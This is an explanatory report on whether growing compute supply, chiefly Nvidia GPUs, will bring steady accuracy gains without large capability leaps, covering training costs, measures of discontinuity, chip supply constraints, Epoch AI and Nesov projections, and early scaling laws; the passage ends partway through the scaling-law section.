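# Will scaling compute on Nvidia hardware bring steady accuracy gains without large leaps in capability?

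## What does the forecast claim, and what would count as a leap?

Large language models are programs that produce text and code by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Developers build them by running huge amounts of arithmetic over text, and most use graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the predictions improve in a regular way as model size, data and computing power grow together. A common forecast is that this pattern will continue as developers keep buying chips, making their models steadily more accurate without any sudden large advance in ability.

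People argue about this forecast without agreeing on what would settle it. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "leap", and some from "accuracy", which covers several quite different measurements. These terms are easiest to understand by following one model from the chips to its test scores.

### From chips to a test score

Few developers publish what goes into a model, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full development of a model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

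Their cluster held 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Each GPU processed 1,960 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so the full cluster processed about two million a second. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By a standard rule of thumb, each token requires six operations per parameter, so 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens require roughly 10^24 FLOP.

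Nearly all of this went into pretraining, the first and general stage, which took about 47 days. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a very large dataset, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The measure of success is the loss, the average error of the predictions. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss on a dataset is the mean over its tokens. A correct token given a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, one given 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 100% has a loss of zero. The loss on a whole dataset cannot be zero, because text is never wholly predictable.

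Post-training took about nine more days. The team prepared the model for use by training it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse ones, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added about 8% to the original GPU time, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

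Inference, the use of a finished model to answer, also takes compute, and it takes more when the model writes out long reasoning first. The line between inference and training has blurred. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which studied the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 family, found that most of the time and energy in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts rather than updating the model. It also counted about 4.9 million GPU-hours for generating synthetic training data, on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer. The 56 days on Nvidia hardware amount to under 1.4 million GPU-hours. GPU-hours on the two chips aren't equivalent, and the data was also used for a smaller sister model, but a training run clearly takes a good deal less compute than the whole process of making a model.

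Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the pretrained Olmo 3 scored 43.8% and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2%. Ettinger and colleagues tested the two with different suites, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of post-training. They did use the same suite to test Olmo 3.1 Think and the institute's previous model of the same size, which answers without long reasoning. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest for school students, the older model got 0.9% and the newer one 78.1%. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the older model got 37.2% and the newer one 30.9%. Accuracy therefore rose greatly on one test and fell on the other, with no change in the number of parameters.

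### Three claims that come apart

The forecast has no single source, and the people on record hold different parts of it. The plainest version is *Why 2026 Will Be Shaped by Many Small AI Breakthroughs*, a January 2026 article in MITSMR Middle East, the regional edition of MIT Sloan Management Review. It ends by predicting "several small yet crucial moments" and no single big leap. It opens by citing a consensus among Wall Street analysts that major companies would invest over $500 billion that year, but it never connects this spending to its prediction. The article also makes five specific predictions, about code repositories, health care, robots, small models and cybersecurity, and none depends on a growing supply of compute.

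The connection between compute and accuracy is Nvidia's own selling point. Briski, in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, a post on the company's blog from early 2025, wrote that developers could expect "predictable improvements" from larger models, more data and more compute, and she extended the idea to post-training and inference. She also credited the same scaling with "groundbreaking capabilities", which is hardly a promise of small steps. (Nvidia sells the chips, and both statements help to sell them.)

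A version of the forecast that ties the chips to the trend is available only second-hand, from a listener's notes on *50 AI Predictions for 2026*, an episode of the podcast The AI Daily Brief. The listener wrote that capability would stay on the "meter line", with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips keeping up the trajectory. This is presumably the line that METR, a research organisation, draws through the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. That line rises exponentially, so progress along it would be steady only in the sense that task length would keep doubling at regular intervals.

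The forecast makes three claims. The supply claim is that the hardware will keep coming. The accuracy claim is that accuracy rises smoothly with compute, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The no-leap claim is that capability therefore advances in small steps. Each claim can hold while another fails, although the "therefore" makes them sound like one argument.

Capability can rise even when the supply of compute grows slowly. According to *AI progress is about to speed up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 was a tenfold step up in compute, and compute then grew slowly for about two years. Models still improved impressively, mostly through better algorithms and data. In *AI in 2026*, the investor David Cahn similarly predicted that 2026 would bring both delays in building data centers and a relentless rise in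 the use of AI.

The accuracy claim can also fail even if the supply of chips holds. CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes "broken" scaling laws, which allow for plateaus, sharp transitions and temporary declines in performance. Training can also run into trouble at a company with ready access to chips, such as Nvidia itself. Its technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers a model with 55 billion parameters active per token, whose loss twice began to climb during pretraining, at around 8 trillion and 16 trillion tokens. The engineers traced the first failure to a cut in numerical precision. They never found the cause of the second, and they ended the run at 20 trillion tokens. These failures show that steady gains depend on skilled engineering as well as chips, though a failure inside one run does not refute a law about many runs.

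The same report gives an example of accuracy rising with very little extra compute. Nvidia's engineers trained a pretrained model on a further 100 billion tokens, comparing data mixtures with and without synthetic questions in the style of common benchmarks. Adding the questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while average mathematics scores barely changed (87.6 to 87.9). A plot of the GPQA scores against compute would therefore show a jump that was caused by the change in training data.

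The most important possibility for the forecast as a whole is that accuracy rises steadily but capability still leaps. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it may climb by a few points a year while individual tasks go, one after another, from almost never solved to almost always solved. A user waiting for one of those tasks would see a sudden change. Someone can also predict no leaps while rejecting the rest of the forecast. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out human-level general AI for 2026 and 2027 because he thinks scaling no longer brings worthwhile gains, which is nearly the opposite of Briski's reasoning.

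### Jumps, accelerations and thresholds

Two accounts of AI progress in 2025 disagree about whether there was a leap. *The business of AI in 2026*, a newsletter essay, describes the year as a move away from leaps and towards steadier, incremental gains. *AI progress, after 2025*, from Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, has a section headed "2025 was not incremental" and describes a genuine leap without a single breakthrough. Both essays discuss the same models, but "leap" can mean at least three different things.

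One is a jump, a single result far above the trend. The most careful attempt to measure jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small research group kept extending until 2020 and which covers technologies from pyramids to superconductors. The group converts each new record into years of progress at the earlier rate and subtracts the years that really passed:

years early = (new value − old value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

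In AI Impacts' worked example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the device came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more a large one. It reserves "robust" for clear departures from a well-formed trend, because a departure from an irregular trend is weak evidence of a discontinuity.

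Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so this share is closer to an upper bound than to a base rate. Whether a discontinuity appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend, but did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

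Neither of the AI cases in the collection contains a jump equal to ten years of progress. One case is the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other is the error rate of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose win in a 2012 contest many people remember as the start of modern AI. This is weak support for the forecast, because the ten-year threshold suits slower fields, such as bridges and steamships. If a measure doubles every six months, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, and almost no single jump will be that large.

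Months are a better measure of a leap, and the same method applies. The number of months a system is ahead of the trend equals the number of doublings times the doubling time, minus the time elapsed. Suppose AI systems can finish one-hour tasks and that length doubles every six months. The trend predicts four-hour tasks a year later. If a system can finish sixteen-hour tasks by then, it has gone through four doublings, or two years of progress, in one year, so it is twelve months early.

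An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, and it can matter more than the initial jump. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put the 1956 airspeed record only 19 years ahead of trend, but the yearly gain in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Progress in superconductors rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year after a new material in 1987. When a trend is exponential, an acceleration shortens the doubling time. If the doubling time falls from six months to four, the measure grows 64-fold in two years instead of 16-fold, yet after the first four months it is just two months ahead of the old trend, which is well within the noise of most benchmarks. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sensibly starts a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two surprises in a row. Under this rule, an acceleration is well under way before anyone can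 confirm it.

A threshold crossing is the point at which a task becomes possible. CeSIA gives the example of Parti, an image generator that researchers built in several sizes and tested with an identical prompt. The model began to spell the words in its pictures correctly somewhere between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. That less than sevenfold increase in size made it usable for anyone who needs a legible sign in a picture. A smoother measure may show no jump at such a crossing. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained on little compute score no better than random guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests (25% with four options). The team therefore guided its small experiments with a loss-like measure on the same tasks, which can show improvement while the score is still at chance.

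### Why the same curve looks steady and dramatic

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 1,024 after five years. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances mean equal ratios, this growth is a straight line. On an ordinary chart, where equal distances mean equal amounts, the line looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply, because the last doubling adds 512, more than the nine earlier doublings together. The growth rate is the same throughout. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one because a process can overwhelm the people living through it while still following the same curve.

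"Steady" can mean growth by equal amounts or by equal ratios, and anyone who forecasts steady progress has to say which. The choice can determine whether an advance counts as a leap. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate rises over time.

Percentages mislead in the other direction. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model that goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5% seems to be improving more slowly, although it has halved its errors each time. Someone who has to check every mistake by hand would have half as much work after each step.

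### What would count for or against each claim

The supply claim can be tested against the compute that developers install and the size of their largest training runs. Growth at about the pace of recent years would support the claim, while a year or more well below that pace would count against it, whether chips, electricity or money ran short. On money, one contributor to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI experts predict what will happen in 2026* expected data-center investment to continue but doubted that it could keep absorbing capital without limit. A large shift to chips from AMD or Google would refute only the part of the forecast about Nvidia.

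Testing the accuracy claim requires a prediction made in advance. Developers fit a curve to the losses of small models and extend it to predict the loss of a large one. The claim gains support if the large model's loss lands near the curve and benchmark scores rise roughly in step. It loses support if much more compute doesn't lower the loss, or if the loss falls far below the curve, because an unexpectedly large gain isn't steady either. Data and method must stay the same across the models. Otherwise, the effect of a change like the one Nvidia's engineers made with synthetic questions will be mistaken for an effect of scale.

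The no-leap claim is the hardest to define precisely. Most importantly, someone has to choose the measure, the trend and the margin before the result comes in. A robust result many months ahead of trend would count against the claim, as would a doubling time that shortens and stays short over several models. Some task becomes possible every year, so a newly possible task counts against the claim only if it is important and someone named both the task and the success rate it requires beforehand.

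Governments have begun to plan along these lines. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off relative to current trends. The claim that there will be no large leaps could be true in any of these scenarios except acceleration or take-off. It would be true even if progress stalled completely, but the prediction of steady gains would then be false, so an absence of leaps cannot by itself confirm the forecast.

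## How much more compute will Nvidia and its rivals supply?

The compute in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips has grown about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. Each factor has a different limit, so the supply claim is easier to judge one factor at a time.

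### Where the growth comes from

The three factors multiply to about 3.6 (1.7 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 3.57). The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so we can use logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the growth. The natural logarithms are 0.53 for more chips, 0.41 for longer runs and 0.34 for faster chips, or 42%, 32% and 26% of the total. Faster chips therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth, and developers got the rest by using more chips and running them for longer.

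Epoch AI also gives a higher growth rate for frontier language models, about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Over five years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 600, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about 3,100. Rounding doesn't explain the gap between the two rates, since the product is only 3.9 even with each factor at the top of its rounding range.

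Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of models and years. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest language models at any given time had grown 5.0-fold a year since mid-2020. For the ten largest models of any kind, it had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with an interval from 3.6 to 4.9, so the decomposition only just fits. Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the 4.2 estimate to 3.3.

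Comparing two models gives a rate in between. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2×10^25 FLOP to train. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year.

### What changes between chip generations

Nvidia's recent generations are Ampere (the A100 chip), Hopper (the H100), Blackwell and, since 2026, Vera Rubin. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, estimates how the first three affected the largest training systems. The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, and the last column assumes about three and a half months of training at 40% of peak speed.

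| Year of training | Chips | Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Speed of the system (FLOP per second) | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 | 0.3×10^15 | 7.2×10^18 | 2×10^25 |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 | 1×10^15 | 1×10^20 | 3×10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 2.5×10^15 | 1.1×10^21 | 4×10^27 |

The 40% is realistic. The Olmo 3 run described earlier processed 1,960 tokens a second on each H100, which works out at about 38% of the chip's peak.

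A Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on the same arithmetic, but it contains two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), each only about 1.25 times as fast as the H100's. Nesov puts the full cost of a training system, including buildings and networking, at about $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per Blackwell chip. The compute a fixed budget buys therefore roughly doubled in two years. That is 1.42-fold growth a year, close to the long-run rate of 1.39 that he cites from Epoch AI.

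Nvidia's advertised gains are usually much larger than this, partly because of number precision. Storing each number in fewer bits makes it less precise but lets the chip process more numbers at once. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits and 2×10^15 at 8 bits, and Blackwell also supports 4-bit arithmetic. An advertisement comparing Blackwell at 4 bits with the H100 at 16 bits would show a tenfold gain, made up of a factor of four from shorter numbers, two from the second die and 1.25 from faster silicon.

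Shorter numbers help only if the model still trains well with them. Developers have moved much of their training to 8 bits, but the precision failure in Nvidia's Nemotron run shows the risk of using fewer.

Chip generations also differ in memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes two terabytes at 16 bits, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer has to spread the model over at least 25 chips. Memory speed matters too, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token of an answer, and their arithmetic units often sit idle during the wait.

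When a model is spread over many chips, they must also constantly exchange intermediate results. Hopper servers usually join eight GPUs with Nvidia's fastest links, while the main Blackwell and Rubin racks join 72. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia introduced Rubin as six chips designed to work together, with processors and networking in a single rack.

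These improvements mainly make inference, the running of finished models, cheaper. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through many steps with tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, so part of the advertised gain beyond raw arithmetic is real. Pretraining benefits less because it processes many tokens at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busier.

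### How fast supply is growing

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that new capacity, meaning the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

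The 2.5 is close to the decomposition's combined figure for more chips and faster chips (1.7 × 1.4 = 2.4). One figure describes the whole market and the other describes large training runs, so the match could be partly luck. Still, it suggests hardware supply supports growth of about 2.5-fold a year. When training runs grow faster than that, the extra growth has to come from longer runs or from giving one run a larger share of the world's chips, and neither can increase indefinitely.

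Nvidia's sales show no sign of a slowdown. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion, up 110%. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new Rubin systems contributed nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments. The largest cloud companies had these systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

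Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027. In August it had said 70%. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, explained that this was the most its secured supply would allow, not a forecast of demand. If a dollar keeps buying about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, 75% more revenue means roughly 2.45 times as much compute, almost exactly the current pace. This estimate could be too high, because Nvidia plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028 to recover higher component costs.

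A chip seller naturally says that demand exceeds supply, so rental prices are a useful second indicator. Observer reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Rents for the newer Blackwell Ultra B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Old computing equipment normally gets cheaper to rent, so these increases point to a real shortage. (The figures come from Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, who was also interim chief executive at the time, so they aren't fully independent.)

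### Does the forecast depend on Nvidia?

At the start of 2026, Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provided most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a brief summary of Epoch AI's data. Google's share has since grown. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which produces Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The newer TPUs are also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

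Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 21% in its latest quarter. Nvidia's share of the market has probably slipped, but these figures can't establish its new share because the two quarters cover different periods and revenue doesn't directly measure compute. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia CFO Colette Kress largely sidestepped an analyst's question about whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips.

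Developers can already train leading models without Nvidia. Google trains its own on TPUs, and Anthropic uses Amazon's chips as well as Google's. Amazon built Anthropic a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, and for a time it was the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of. The general forecast therefore depends on a growing supply of chips, whether or not Nvidia makes them.

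Nvidia's schedule still matters a great deal to some companies. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that a company without TPUs at gigawatt scale can't serve the next size of flagship model to all its users until it has racks of Rubin Ultra, the generation after Rubin. Nesov expected most of those racks to be ready only in 2029, and he named OpenAI as a company that would have to wait. A delay at Nvidia might therefore change which developer leads without slowing the whole field much.

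Switching suppliers helps less when the shortage is further up the supply chain. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their most advanced chips and on the same few makers of memory. If memory runs short, all three have fewer chips to install.

### What could slow the supply

Memory and packaging are currently the tightest constraints. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory right next to its processor dies, and advanced packaging joins the two. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the dies, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Nvidia has responded by ordering years ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and that multiyear memory contracts explain most of the latest increase. Nvidia expects to take $203 billion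 of this supply in fiscal 2028.

The dies could become the bottleneck later. A reader commenting on Nesov's essay estimated that AI chips used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2025. Manufacturers could therefore make more AI chips by shifting capacity from phones and computers. Once AI takes most of that capacity, growth depends on how fast the industry builds new factories.

Electricity is so far keeping pace at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much compute every year.

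Power and land seem to be in place for the near future. In early December 2026, an Nvidia representative said that data-center capacity for 2027 was largely in line with plans, as was part of the capacity for 2028. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls* adds that more work remains, including answering the concerns of communities near the sites. Local opposition can delay a campus by years, but a developer can often build elsewhere, so the effect on total supply is hard to estimate and probably small before 2028.

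Export rules affect where chips go more than how many exist. The US Commerce Department issued new controls in November 2026, and Nvidia can now ship only to customers who certify that they know who is allowed inside their data centers. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Kress expected results to stay strong because demand was far above supply. With demand that high, chips that one buyer can't have will go to another. China accounted for $2.4 billion of Nvidia's data-center sales in the latest quarter, about 2% of the total, and the company assumes no sales there in its forecast for the next quarter.

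The forecast may therefore fail in China even if it holds in the United States. About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Huawei's large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest in the world. Smuggling narrows the gap a little. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

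Money is a more serious limit. Epoch AI estimated that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, further growth in spending requires borrowing, outside investors or higher income. Nvidia already guarantees some customers' obligations. Tom's Hardware puts its maximum exposure under these guarantees at $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports a single campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Such guarantees keep sales growing, but if demand for AI services disappointed, Nvidia would lose orders and have to cover some of its customers' obligations at the same time.

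The length of training runs has the firmest limit. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely, because training methods improve so quickly that a developer would be locked into outdated ones. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for 72 days in 2024. If runs lengthened 1.5-fold a year from there, they would last a full year by 2028. Epoch AI also gives a slower rate, 20% a year for notable models since 2010, which would delay the limit until the 2030s. Once runs stop getting longer, compute would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, according to the decomposition.

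Developers could make up some of the difference by devoting a larger share of their compute to their biggest training runs. According to Epoch AI, final training runs account for a minority of the compute that AI companies use for research and development. A company can raise that share for a few years, but it would run fewer experiments.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2.

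The researchers estimated electricity demand, for example, by scaling up from Llama 3.1. That model used 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A 2030 run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times the power of Llama 3.1, or roughly six gigawatts.

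They compared this demand with the likely supply. A single campus of one to five gigawatts would allow runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP, and linking data centers across the United States would raise the upper end to 2×10^30. Chip production would allow between 10^29 and 5×10^30, with a central estimate of 9×10^29. The range for training data, covered in the next section, was even wider. The highest limit came from latency, the minimum time each training step takes however many chips share the work, which would cap runs between 3×10^30 and 10^32. Electricity was therefore likely to limit runs first, followed by chip manufacturing.

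The projection still looks feasible two years later. Getting from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 to 2×10^29 at the end of 2030 would require about threefold growth a year. That is slower than the recent growth of training runs, but faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip supply. If runs grew only 2.4-fold a year, the largest would reach about 6×10^28 FLOP, less than a third of the projection. The New Carlisle site has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach six gigawatts in about two more years.

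The study covered only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would pay for it, which later critics treat as the deciding question.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI itself was one of those critics, arguing in a 2025 essay that growth in compute would probably slow soon because larger projects take longer to complete. Investors facing uncertain returns are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once. They will fund perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait to see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. The length of each wait depends on the lead time, which is the time between planning a project and releasing its product. The essay includes estimates of lead times for each scale of investment.

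| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

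As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added waits would delay it until around 2035. The argument applies mainly to a developer's whole stock of compute. According to the essay, training runs could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers gave them a larger share of that stock.

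The essay raises some good objections to this. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, rather than the typical one to two years. Investors may also find ways to judge returns before a product is on sale. Lead times could grow by as little as four months for each tenfold increase.

Nvidia's recent orders weaken the argument further. The company committed to the next generation before seeing the returns on the current one. It more than tripled its supply commitments in six months, and $26 billion of them fall in fiscal 2030 or later. Kress has also said that Nvidia could pay suppliers in advance so that they expand sooner. Nvidia does have to order this far ahead because new factories and memory lines take years to build, but so far buyers have been willing to take the risk that the essay expected them to avoid.

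### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

In the table above, the speed of the largest training system rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth comes from spending. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion, and Nesov estimated $22–28 billion for the 2026 system, a 2.35-fold increase a year. At the same rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which he called "borderline plausible". A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and he thinks nobody will build it unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

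Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

Readers of the essay disputed the size of the slowdown. One multiplied the annual growth in chip efficiency (1.35), chip output (1.65) and the share of output that goes into one run (1.5) to get 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure. But this reader expected 1.56-fold growth a year after the slowdown instead of 1.4, because factories would go on expanding. A 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years instead of 22. Another reader pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand weakened, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing all the avoidable margin would save less than three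 of the 22 years, because it can happen only once.

Nesov's numbers for the years before 2028 have held up, though it is too early to say whether he is right about 2028 itself. Epoch AI's record for a single site stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and doubling every seven months would bring it to about 1.1 million two years later, almost exactly the size of the system he described for 2026. The $105 billion of credit support for the Ohio campus makes his $140 billion system for 2028 look less extreme than it did in 2025, although the support covers long leases and isn't directly comparable to a construction cost. Nvidia's roadmap also fits his timing. He expected most Rubin Ultra racks to arrive only by 2029, and MarketBeat reports that the company now refers to Rubin Ultra in 2028 and to its successor, Feynman, in 2029.

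Nesov expected the slowdown only if AI failed to earn enough to justify further spending, which is less certain. According to MarketBeat, Nvidia's representative told Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS that she had seen no data suggesting a peak in 2027 or 2028, and pointed to more than $2.5 trillion in cloud agreements that buyers still had to fulfil. These agreements make a sharp drop in 2027 unlikely, but they don't settle what will happen in 2029, because a customer that runs short of money can't fulfil them.

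Epoch AI's projection and Nesov's slowdown give similar figures for 2030. Nesov's $140 billion system would allow a run of 5×10^28 FLOP. If spending then stopped growing, two years of cheaper chips would double that to about 10^29, half of what Epoch AI thought feasible. The forecasts differ more in the 2030s, when compute would grow 1.4-fold a year or considerably faster, depending on spending. A tenfold increase in compute takes 17 months at fivefold annual growth, a little over two and a half years at 2.4-fold, and nearly seven years at 1.4-fold.

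## Why does each tenfold increase in compute improve prediction by less?

Scaling laws are fitted curves that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. The claim that more compute will bring steady accuracy gains depends on how these curves bend and how far they can be extrapolated.

### The first laws

The best-known early version came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

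L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. The drops are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less.

An informal explanation is that text contains a huge number of rare patterns. A model learns common grammar and famous facts early in training. The remaining patterns occur once in a billion tokens, then once in ten billion, and learning them takes far more text and a model with room to store them.

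This power law can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they estimated that the law would break down at or before 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-4 took roughly 20 times that much. Their estimate assumed that developers would follow their advice to increase training data only slowly, but developers soon stopped doing so.

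### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula with three parts:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with C ≈ 6ND

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, as in the Olmo 3 example.
- E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because people could have continued most sentences in several ways.
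- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text.
- A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink.

The two penalties add up to the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. At a loss of 1.69, a predictor gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of e^(−1.69), or about 18%, so even an ideal predictor would be far from certain about most text.

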